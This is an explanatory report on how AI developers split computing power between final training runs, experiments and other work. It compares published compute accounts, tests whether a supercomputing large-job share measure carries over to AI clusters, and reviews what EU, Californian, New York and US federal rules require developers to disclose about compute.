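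*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, between DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours and the 30.84 million that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Both figures are for training a released model. The two models trained on similar numbers of tokens, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, which explains the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours. This is good evidence that a model with DeepSeek's design takes relatively little compute to train, but it does not show how much compute DeepSeek used to find that design.

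*DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI systems that write and check research reports, contains the opposite mistake. In one of its examples, an AI fact-checker dismisses the $5.6 million as an outside estimate that DeepSeek never reported, but DeepSeek gives the figure in both a table and the text.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how large the excluded costs were. If the final run had used 63% of DeepSeek's compute, as it did for SmolLM3, the total would have been about $9 million at the same price. If it had used 18%, as it did for Olmo 3, the total would have been $31 million.

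### Reports from 2026

The Olmo 3 account is still unusual. In May 2026, Morrison and colleagues wrote that developers report almost none of the costs of the full development process.

Some newer reports give more detail about the final run, in which post-training can now take more compute than pretraining. Reflection's figures for Beam imply about 7 million GPU-hours for its main reinforcement-learning campaign, more than twice as many as for pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3, all of post-training took 0.2% of the total. Reporting only pretraining would have covered nearly the whole final run in 2024, but could now leave out most of it.

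In other 2026 releases, final runs are hard to separate from experiments. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, which the developer released for others to use and also used to test the data, architecture and training recipe for the large model. Their training runs count as final runs only because the developer released the models.

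### Older accounts

Developers have estimated how much of their computing goes to work outside the final run since at least 2022. That year, BigScience, an international collaboration, released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The paper *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that the final run produced about 37% of the emissions from the project's computing on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, and that intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work produced the rest. It also cites an estimate that experiments and other preparatory work roughly doubled the carbon footprint of training OPT, a similar model from Meta.

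In 2022, Meta's researchers also published a paper on the environmental effects of the company's AI. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on a later family of models, takes its formula for energy use from that paper. The formula multiplies GPU-hours by the power of each GPU and by a factor for the data centre's overheads, such as cooling. It works equally well for experiments if the developer has recorded the GPU-hours spent on them.

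### The accounts side by side

The ratio in this table is other compute divided by final-run compute. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios and shares can be compared, and only roughly.

| Project | Final-run compute | Other compute | Ratio | Final-run share | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 37% of emissions | 63% of emissions | 1.7 | 37% | Work on other machines |
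| OPT, 2022 | About half of emissions | About half of emissions | About 1 | About 50% | No breakdown given |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2.79 million GPU-hours | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Earlier research and experiments |
| OLMo models, 2025 study | 913 MWh | 459 MWh | 0.5 | 67% (60% without unreleased models) | Post-training |
| SmolLM3, 2025 | 276,480 GPU-hours | 161,280 GPU-hours | 0.6 | 63% | Post-training and its experiments |
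| Marin 32B, 2025 | 6.44 trillion tokens | 1.09 trillion tokens | 0.2 | 85% | All separate experiments |
| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 report | 1.38 million GPU-hours | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Recipe development on smaller models |
| Olmo 3 family, 2026 account | 1.49 million GPU-hours | 6.85 million GPU-hours | 4.6 | 18% | 4.9 million GPU-hours of data generation |

### Why might open projects have higher shares?

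Most of the open projects used a larger share of their compute for final runs than the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, which used 9.6–22.6%. Olmo 3 is the exception, and it also has the most complete account among the open projects.

Differences in scope explain part of the gap. Hugging Face counted the pretraining of one model, while a company's R&D bill covers everything it works on. Hugging Face's own R&D bill would also include its work on models for images and robots and on datasets such as FineWeb-Edu, which it used in SmolLM3's experiments.

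The other explanations are conjecture. Open projects may need fewer experiments because they start from designs that others have already tested. SmolLM3 uses an architecture like that of Meta's Llama models and builds on the recipe for SmolLM2. Hugging Face recommends this approach because it draws on years of accumulated knowledge. But Olmo 3 also stayed close to its predecessor's architecture, and development still took 82% of its GPU-hours.

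The final run may also account for a higher share of compute when a small model is trained for a very long time, because the compute used for preparatory experiments need not grow in proportion to the length of the run. SmolLM3 trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 for the larger Olmo 3 model.

Frontier companies may also do more research that has no connection to their next release. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presents the company's first model from a new development process as one product of a system for continual improvement. If other companies work this way, many of this year's experiments are for later, larger models. When budgets are growing quickly, these experiments could easily use more compute than the final runs of the models released that year. This would lower final runs' share of the year's compute, even if each model eventually had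 a large final run.

Morrison and colleagues argue instead that a low final-run share is typical of modern language-model development, because their result for Olmo 3 falls within the range for the three companies. The agreement could be a coincidence, since their figure is a share of GPU-hours for one family of models and the others are shares of company-wide spending. But Olmo 3 does suggest that a developer can have a low final-run share without training very large models that it never releases. The institute worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model, so most of its development compute probably went to smaller models.

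## Can the supercomputing measure be applied to AI?

AI job logs show large jobs' share of the time on one cluster, while company accounts show final training runs' share of R&D compute spending, so the two figures can differ widely and both be right. On the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Kalos cluster, jobs on at least 256 GPUs took over 96% of GPU time, and on each of Meta's two research clusters they took more than half. But final training runs took only about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The reasons for this gap also affect whether an AI developer could usefully report a large-job share like Oak Ridge's.

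### Reconciling the logs with the accounts

Some large jobs are experiments. Microsoft AI trained versions 2 and 3 of its base model on 4,096 GPUs, and versions 4 and 5 on about 8,200. Only version 5 became the basis of MAI-Thinking-1. All four runs would appear in a log as very large jobs, but if they had lasted equally long, version 5 would have used a third of the total GPU-hours.

A threshold of 256 GPUs is also low for a big developer. It is 1.6% of Meta's larger research cluster and less than 1% of the GPUs that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. Even the Allen Institute's four learning-rate tests for Olmo 3 would each count as large.

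Finally, each log covers one cluster, or a few, while the accounts cover everything the company uses for R&D. These differences multiply:

Final-run share = cluster's part of R&D compute × large jobs' part of the cluster × final runs' part of the large jobs

Suppose a cluster supplies 40% of a developer's R&D compute, large jobs take 66% of the cluster (the figure for Meta's larger cluster), and final runs take 35% of the large jobs' time. Final runs then account for 0.40 × 0.66 × 0.35, or about 9%, of the developer's R&D compute. This assumes that final runs take place only on that cluster and only in large jobs, and that a chip-hour costs the same everywhere.

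None of the developers discussed so far has published all three factors for the same fleet, so outsiders cannot tell whether most of the gap comes from large runs that developers never release or from small experiments on other clusters.

### Runs made of many jobs

A training run rarely passes through the scheduler as one uninterrupted job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ten days of training on 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, during which the program started 28 times. Faults caused some of the interruptions, and engineers caused others by stopping the run to change the training method or speed up the program. Across the company's platform, deliberate stops made up 17% of about 55,000 interruptions in three months. *BootSeer*, another ByteDance paper, describes a job on 4,864 GPUs that had 26 full startups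 in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging.

Restarts affect the large-job share when some parts of a run are too small to pass the threshold. Wan and colleagues describe a typical pretraining run that begins with a small-scale warm-up and adds machines in a later stage, when the model learns to handle longer texts. An analyst must then decide whether to judge each part separately or assign the whole run the size of its largest part.

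Scientists also split long calculations. Summit limited each job to 24 hours, so a week-long simulation took at least seven jobs. Oak Ridge's rule applies to each job separately. But simulation programs usually stay the same throughout a calculation, while ByteDance's engineers keep revising their programs.

The number of jobs in the log also depends on the scheduling software. *System architecture*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website about supercomputer design, explains that when one node crashes under Slurm, the whole training job ends. Many AI companies use Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, with a tool called Ray. Together they can replace the failed part on a spare node while the job continues. Even under Slurm, a restart may not create a new job. According to Kokolis and colleagues, Meta's clusters automatically resubmit a job that ended because of a hardware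 fault under its original job number.

AI companies use both Slurm and Kubernetes, and *System architecture* calls it a common myth that only scientists use Slurm while AI companies use Kubernetes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI train models with Kubernetes, but Meta's research clusters run Slurm. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, uses Slurm for training and Kubernetes for inference. Companies that use Kubernetes don't necessarily keep worse records. Microsoft AI's operators, for example, can look up each job's queue, priority, nodes and number of restarts.

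### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes inference, which generates attempts at tasks, with training. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) explains that a chip's memory speed limits the inference, while its arithmetic speed limits the training.

The simplest of several ways to arrange this work is for all the chips to alternate between generating attempts and training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for reinforcement learning, says that most GPUs then sit idle until the slowest attempt in each batch is finished. Miles can avoid this by running generation and training at the same time on separate pools of GPUs. The software in *CTRL* (2026) runs both at once on the same GPUs and adjusts how much of each chip's computing capacity goes to training. A log of chip-hours would not show how much of such a job was training and how much was inference.

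When one pool of chips generates attempts and another trains the model, a log could list them as one job or two. Microsoft AI describes the pools as parts of one job. Its largest such job used 4,864 chips, with 4,096 generating attempts and 768 training the model. Under Oak Ridge's 20% rule, this job would count as large on a cluster of up to 24,320 chips. If a log listed the pools as two jobs, the generating pool would count as large on clusters of up to 20,480 chips, and the training pool only on clusters of up to 3,840.

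Judging the run by its training pool alone would not work well, because the size of that pool depends on the software. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) gives a simple model of the speed of such a run:

Speed = the smaller of (T × training GPUs ÷ all GPUs) and (G × generating GPUs ÷ all GPUs)

Here T is how fast all the GPUs together could train if they did nothing else, and G is how fast they could generate if they did only that. Suppose eight GPUs could together train on 100 attempts a minute or generate 60. With three GPUs training and five generating, both groups handle 37.5 attempts a minute, and any other split is slower.

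In a real test on eight GPUs, the best split for AREAL-DTA was also three GPUs training and five generating. AREAL-DTA speeds up training by reusing calculations that several attempts share. The best split for the older AReaL software was six training and two generating, so the better software halved the best size for the training pool.

Scientific jobs also combine different programs. A climate simulation may run its atmosphere and ocean models on separate groups of nodes within one job, and all the nodes count towards its size. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement-learning run should count as one job because its two pools constantly exchange data and neither is much use alone. However, the pools are more loosely connected than the parts of most simulations. Microsoft AI's run continues when individual generating servers fail, while a failed node normally ends a simulation.

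### Sweeps of experiments

AI developers often train a group of models to answer one question. To test a change to a model's design, Microsoft AI trains models of several sizes, all with the same number of tokens per parameter, and checks whether the change still helps as the models grow. The models in this "scaling ladder", as Microsoft AI calls it, range from 365 million to 35.6 billion parameters in use per token, so the experiments behind one decision can include jobs of very different sizes. Other sweeps, like those at the Vector Institute, consist entirely of small jobs.

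Sweeps are also used outside AI. Weather forecasters run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain a forecast is, and they call the group an ensemble. If they submit 50 simulations of 100 nodes each together, the scheduler records one job on 5,000 nodes, but if they submit them separately, it records 50 small jobs. Submitting them together is the same bundling that Sandia's staff expected on Red Storm.

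In either field, counting a group of jobs as one changes what the share measures. A pretraining run needs all its chips at once, with fast connections between them, but the experiments in a sweep can run one after another or in different buildings. Adding those experiments together shows how much computing went into one question, which is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the work needed a large connected machine.

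### Several sites and several kinds of chip

Oak Ridge calculates the share separately for each of its machines. It is less clear what counts as one machine for an AI developer. Microsoft AI typically has one Kubernetes cluster per data-centre building, but a large job can span several clusters. If each cluster kept its own log, a 6,000-chip job split evenly between two buildings might appear as two 3,000-chip jobs. Microsoft AI used a single site for its main pretraining run, partly to keep all the hardware the same.

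Amazon's Project Rainier, which Anthropic uses for Claude, covers a much wider area. Semafor reported in December 2024 that it would consist of several locations connected to act as one computer. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites an unnamed source who places them in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Amazon confirms that the project spans several data centres and handles both training and inference. These reports do not establish that any single training run has used sites in all three states at once. Semafor noted that developers trained most leading models in a single building because slow links between buildings could delay the work.

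Anthropic's fleet also shows how much a relative threshold depends on what counts as one machine. By October 2025, Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company has since agreed to use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The 20% rule would set the threshold at 200,000 chips for Rainier and about 44,000 for Colossus 1, so a training run on 100,000 chips would count as large on Colossus 1 but not on Rainier.

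Treating the two as one machine would require a common unit, and the conversion depends on the number format. Albergotti quotes an Amazon engineer who puts Rainier's potential speed at 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If that figure is for all million chips, each performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The H100's peak is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so one Trainium2 would equal about 1.3 H100s if Amazon's figure is for 16-bit, but about 0.66 if it is for 8-bit.

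Training a single model can also use several number formats. Microsoft AI's pretraining mixes 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit operations. Its reinforcement learning uses 16-bit arithmetic on both the chips that generate outputs and the chips that train the model, because small numerical differences between them can make training unstable.

To convert chip-hours, an analyst needs to know which chips each job used. The cluster in *BootSeer* contains Nvidia H800s, A100s and much older V100s. On the University of Chicago's cluster, users can request a particular GPU model, but the accounting records show only that a job used a GPU.

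Scientific computing has dealt with mixed hardware before. Simakov and colleagues converted processor cores on many machines into equivalent Kraken cores, while the Department of Energy's centres avoid the problem by publishing a separate figure for each machine. An AI developer could likewise publish one for each cluster, as long as few jobs crossed between clusters.

### Chips that train at night

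Albergotti writes that most of Rainier's chips run inference. Anthropic reportedly uses some of them for training runs in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when customers need the chips.

Anthropic's limits on customers are consistent with a strong daily cycle in demand. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had introduced usage caps at peak hours. When Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal, it stopped lowering usage limits at peak hours for some subscribers to its coding tool, Claude Code. The extra capacity may also have changed how Anthropic schedules training.

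Whether a run that is active only at night counts as large depends on the definition. Suppose a developer uses 70,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers around the clock, and the other 30,000 to serve customers for 14 hours a day and train one model for ten. The run uses 30% of the chips while it is active, which passes the 20% threshold, but it averages only 12,500 chips, or 12.5%, over the whole day. If the denominator includes only R&D, the run accounts for 100% of the chip-hours. Because the run stops each morning, a month of it may also appear in the log as 30 jobs.

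Scientific centres have similar problems on a smaller scale. When Argonne calculates its threshold, it excludes the Polaris nodes it reserves for urgent work, which is easy because that set of nodes is fixed. A developer that moves chips between uses every day would have to record when each chip was available for R&D.

### A worked example

A single month on an imaginary cluster shows how much these choices matter. The cluster has 10,000 identical chips, so 7.2 million chip-hours are available in 30 days. Jobs use 5.76 million of them:

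| Work | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,000 | 20 days | 1.92 million |
| Ten related experiments | 400 each | 10 days each | 0.96 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 training, 1,500 generating | 15 days | 0.72 million |
| Data generation | 1,000 | 30 days | 0.72 million |
| Small jobs | Under 100 each | Various | 1.44 million |

Under the 20% rule, a job needs 2,000 chips to count as large. Pretraining passes easily. Reinforcement learning barely passes if its two pools count as one job, but neither pool passes by itself. The ten experiments pass only if they run at the same time and count as one sweep on 4,000 chips.

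| What counts as one job | Large jobs' chip-hours | Divided by | Large-job share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reinforcement-learning pool | 1.92 million | 5.76 million used | 33% |
| All of reinforcement learning | 2.64 million | 5.76 million used | 46% |
| All of reinforcement learning, and the sweep | 3.60 million | 5.76 million used | 62.5% |
| Each reinforcement-learning pool | 1.92 million | 7.2 million available | 27% |

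If the cluster belongs to a fleet of 50,000 chips and the rule applies to the whole fleet, the threshold rises to 10,000 chips. None of this work then qualifies as large, even if the sweep counts as one job, so its large-job share is zero.

The table's 46% figure is the easiest to defend as a counterpart to Oak Ridge's. It counts reinforcement learning like a simulation with several connected parts and excludes experiments that could have run separately. The 62.5% figure instead measures the share of computing that went into large pieces of research.

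With an absolute threshold, the large-job share depends less on how the log divides reinforcement learning. With a threshold of 1,000 chips, the data generation counts as large, and so does the generating pool even when it is listed separately. The share is 55% if reinforcement learning is two jobs and 58% if it is one, so the gap shrinks from about 12 percentage points to three. Counting the sweep as one job still raises the share a lot, to 75%.

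The example also reproduces the apparent conflict between logs and accounts. Suppose pretraining and reinforcement learning together produce the only model the developer releases. Its final run takes 46% of the chip-hours used on this cluster, but only 9% of those used across the fleet if the other 40,000 chips are equally busy with other R&D.

### Do AI's own efficiency measures fill the gap?

AI developers already track several measures of how well they use their chips. Besides model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the most common are goodput and effective training time, though their definitions vary.

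Microsoft AI defines goodput as the ideal duration of a training run divided by its actual duration. Its main pretraining run reached 90%, with 51 hours lost, so it must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from periods when MFU fell below its usual level. Training stopped altogether for 14 hours, and repeating work after returning to an earlier checkpoint took 6.5 hours. MFU in the same run was only about 20%, so a goodput of 90% does not mean that the chips worked at 90% of their peak speed.

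Kokolis and colleagues use "goodput" for the productive work of a whole cluster. For single runs they use the effective training time ratio, which is productive time divided by all the time the run was either active or waiting in the queue. They combine all the scheduler jobs that belong to one run, which solves the problem of restarts for this purpose. For a long run that spends little time in the queue, they estimate the ratio as follows:

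Effective training time ratio ≈ [1 − N × r × (u + t ÷ 2)] ÷ (1 + w ÷ t)

N is the number of nodes, r the number of failures per node per day, u the time needed to restart, t the time between checkpoints and w the time each checkpoint adds, with all times in days. On average, a failure wipes out half the work between two checkpoints, so the formula contains t ÷ 2.

The 4,000-chip pretraining run in the example would need 500 nodes of eight GPUs. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, something would fail every 7.4 hours. If restarting and saving a checkpoint each take five minutes, as Kokolis and colleagues assume, the best interval between checkpoints is about 67 minutes, and the run would spend about 85% of its time making progress.

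Other definitions would give the same run a different score. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) defines effective training time as the fraction of a run's total time spent on new training data, summed over all attempts:

Effective training time = 1 − (time to start + number of failures × time to recover) ÷ total time

The example run would have about 65 failures in 20 days and lose an average of 38 minutes to each, so its score would be about 91%. This is higher than 85% mainly because the formula leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, dividing productive time by the job's total duration. A reader cannot compare that with another company's figure without checking what each company counts as lost time.

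None of these measures shows how a developer divides its chips between jobs. If the managers of the imaginary cluster had cancelled the pretraining run and given its chips to equally efficient small experiments, the large-job share would have fallen from 33% to zero, but the cluster's average MFU, goodput and effective training time would have stayed the same. The measures are still useful for converting chip-hours into FLOP, or for subtracting the chip-hours that failures wasted.

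Google's version of goodput comes closest to filling the gap, because it covers a whole fleet and Google can calculate it separately for different kinds of job. Wongpanich and colleagues report the scheduling part of it, which is the share of time that jobs have all the chips they need, by job size. It is above 95% for every size group and highest for the smallest and largest jobs. Google must already add up chip-time by job size to calculate these figures, but readers cannot work out from the published percentages how much chip-time each group received.

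Wongpanich and colleagues also chart the mix of job sizes in the fleet that runs Google's internal work, and show that extra-large jobs took a growing share over one year. They do not give chip counts for most of the size groups. "Small" means one chip or a handful, and "extra-large" means the biggest requests, which often need several pods (large blocks of connected TPUs). If the chart is weighted by chip-time, Google could turn it into a large-job share by publishing the boundaries between the groups.

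## What must developers disclose?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require developers to report how they divide their computing power between jobs, and neither do US securities rules. The EU comes closest, because its regulators can obtain figures for the compute used for a single model, in both FLOP and chip-days. However, regulators must keep these figures confidential, and the figures exclude most experiments.

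| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Compute information required | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | FLOP, chip-days and energy for training each model | Regulators, on request | No |
| EU, models above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Estimated FLOP and the method of estimating it | European Commission, within two weeks | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | None | No |
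| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | None | No |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Very large training runs and total power of large clusters | Commerce Department | No |
| US voluntary framework of 2026 | Terms not public | Unknown | US government | No |
| US securities rules | In force | Cost of revenue and R&D, in money | Investors | Yes |

### The EU's documentation duty

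The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, since August 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August as planned. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

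The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers to keep technical documentation for each model and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, or to national authorities. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Every developer has to publish a summary of its training data, but the law does not require one for compute.

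The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes a form for the documentation. Its compute fields differ by recipient:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP, to the nearest power of ten |
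| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Compute for inference | FLOP for a benchmark task | The same |

Companies that build products on the model receive none of these figures. The inference field covers a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, so it does not show how much compute the developer uses to serve customers. Developers need to report chip-days to only one significant figure, so an entry of 2 × 10⁵ could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. The code encourages developers to consider publishing what they document, but does not require it.

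Enforcement has so far concentrated on matters other than compute. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office can demand any additional information it needs to check compliance. It could probably ask a developer to justify leaving certain jobs out of a model's compute total, but a demand to know how the developer divides its whole fleet between jobs would be much harder to connect to a duty in the Act.

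One commitment in the code concerns how a company divides its compute. Under Measure 8.2, developers must give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate resources, including compute, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The measure sets no percentage, and a developer can meet it without publishing how much compute those people get.

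### Notification above 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Because developers allocate chips to the main pretraining run in advance, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total training compute before that run begins. If the estimate is too low to require notification, they have to keep monitoring the total as training continues.

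The notification contains the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of the estimation method. The Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but the list would not show how much compute each model took.

The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing it a priority for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

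### How the EU counts training compute

The general rule in the guidelines is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes all compute that directly changed the model's parameters and some that did not.

| Work | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and other later training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
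| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research, such as experiments that lead to more efficient training | No |
| Failed experiments in data generation, if the developer discards the results | No |
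| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a model that scores answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The EU rule leaves most experiments out of the count because they improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Whether a job counts can depend on what the developer does with the result. The Allen Institute did four learning-rate runs for Olmo 3 and merged two of them, and only those two would have counted under the rule.

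The compute used to generate discarded data also counts in some cases but not others. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but none of it counts if the experiment fails and the developer discards every sample.

The guidelines do not mention the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. These attempts probably count, because the training depends on them just as it depends on private synthetic data. This matters for a model like Beam, because most of the chips in its reinforcement-learning campaign were generating attempts.

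The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one of its own large pretraining runs as a single model, so each new round of training, even after release, adds to that model's compute total. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute.

Developers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two methods. One calculates the total from chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, and the other multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. An operation counts the same in every number format, which avoids the conversion problem with mixed fleets.

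The Commission has the power to set a binding method for estimating compute but has not done so yet. Each developer therefore describes its own method on the form. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standard methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for models with complex architectures.

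### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 60 billion parameters, all used for every token. The developer uses an older model with 200 billion parameters to generate 2.5 trillion tokens of private training data, and keeps 0.5 trillion of them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Counted? |
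|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 60 billion × 20 trillion | 7.20 | Yes |
| Mid-training | 6 × 60 billion × 1 trillion | 0.36 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 2.5 trillion | 1.00 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 2 × 60 billion × 5 trillion | 0.60 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: training on attempts | 6 × 60 billion × 4 trillion | 1.44 | Yes |
| Pretraining a different design, later abandoned | Assumed | 6.00 | No |
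| Small experiments | Assumed | 4.00 | No |
| Evaluations and auxiliary models | Assumed | 0.40 | No |

The counted work comes to 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission and would report 1.1 × 10²⁵. Pretraining alone is well below the 10²⁵ threshold. If the developer had planned all the later stages from the start, it would have to notify the Commission before pretraining. If it decided on reinforcement learning only afterwards, the two-week notification period would begin when it learned that the new total would exceed the threshold.

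Small choices can move this model below the threshold. If discarded synthetic data did not count, the total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴. If the developer made all the synthetic data public, generating it would not count, and the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴. The 30% error margin is larger than either difference. A developer whose best estimate was 9.0 × 10²⁴ would not have to notify, even though the true figure could be 1.17 × 10²⁵ and still be within that margin.

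The uncounted work comes to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the counted work. More than half of it is the abandoned pretraining run, which would be one of the largest jobs in any scheduler log. The Commission would learn nothing about this run from the notification unless the developer reused the abandoned model's parameters, which would make the run count.

The EU total also differs from the compute of the final training run, because it includes generating the synthetic data. In the example, the final run accounts for 46% of all the FLOP and the EU total for just over 50%. Someone with every EU notification could therefore estimate final-run compute, though slightly too high, but couldn't calculate its share of developers' overall compute, because the notifications don't include that figure.

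### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses compute only to determine which developers it covers. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later training of the same model. Unlike the EU guidelines, the statute does not list exclusions or mention synthetic data.

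When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with the release date, intended uses and similar details. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to state the training compute. A report published under the Act implies that the model used more than 10²⁶ operations, but a developer can publish the same details voluntarily for a smaller model.

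New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments after the signing brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Neither law requires developers to report their compute.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 depended more on compute. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, counting only the final training run at average market prices for cloud computing. Developers near that limit would have had to calculate roughly the same figure that Denain and Wu estimate from outside to know whether the law applied to them, but they would not have had to publish it. The amendments replaced this test with one based on revenue.

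### US federal rules

The US government briefly imposed a stronger reporting duty. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power if its theoretical maximum exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

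Officials could have used these reports to work out part of how a developer divided its computing power. At an MFU of 40%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fill a cluster at the threshold for 29 days, or about a third of a calendar quarter. Officials would have known the size of the run and the capacity of the cluster, but not what the cluster did for the rest of the quarter. In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

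An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, Lawfare reported in October. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The known terms concern access to models, and the public doesn't know whether the government also asks how much compute those models took.

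### What listed companies must reveal

Securities rules are the only ones in the table that require developers to publish anything about their spending. A company listed in the US must show its cost of revenue separately from other expenses and state its total R&D expense. Management must also discuss important changes in costs and large future commitments, which for an AI developer include contracts for chips and data centres.

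Accountants classify the cost of a chip-hour by how the chip was used. Serving a paying customer is normally a cost of revenue, and training a new model is normally R&D. Both lines of the income statement also include other costs, such as salaries, and companies do not have to show compute separately in either. Anthropic's share-offering documents are more informative than these standard lines because they give a total for compute and infrastructure.

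A new US accounting standard will make spending on compute somewhat easier to estimate. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, listed companies must show how much of each main expense line went to employees, depreciation and certain other costs. An investor could then subtract pay and depreciation from R&D expense. If the developer rents nearly all of its chips, much of the remainder would be compute.

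Even an exact figure for R&D compute would not show job sizes, because accounts group costs by function and period. A developer that spends $100 million on one training run reports the same R&D expense as one that spends $100,000 on each of 1,000 experiments. Cancelling the large run halfway and giving its chips to small experiments would not change the total. A company might have to tell investors about a failed run if the loss was large enough to affect their decisions, but no rule defines a large run or requires companies to report how much of the total went to such runs.

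MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed more detail about their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong, but neither divided it by job. The international accounting standards used there differ from US standards on R&D. Under the international standards, a company must treat some development costs as an asset and spread them over several years, so its R&D expense for one year can be lower than what it spent.

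### The arguments for secrecy

Developers have defended secrecy mainly on competitive grounds. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the training compute, the hardware and the model's size out of its technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument, since the EU AI Act protects trade secrets in the documentation that regulators receive.

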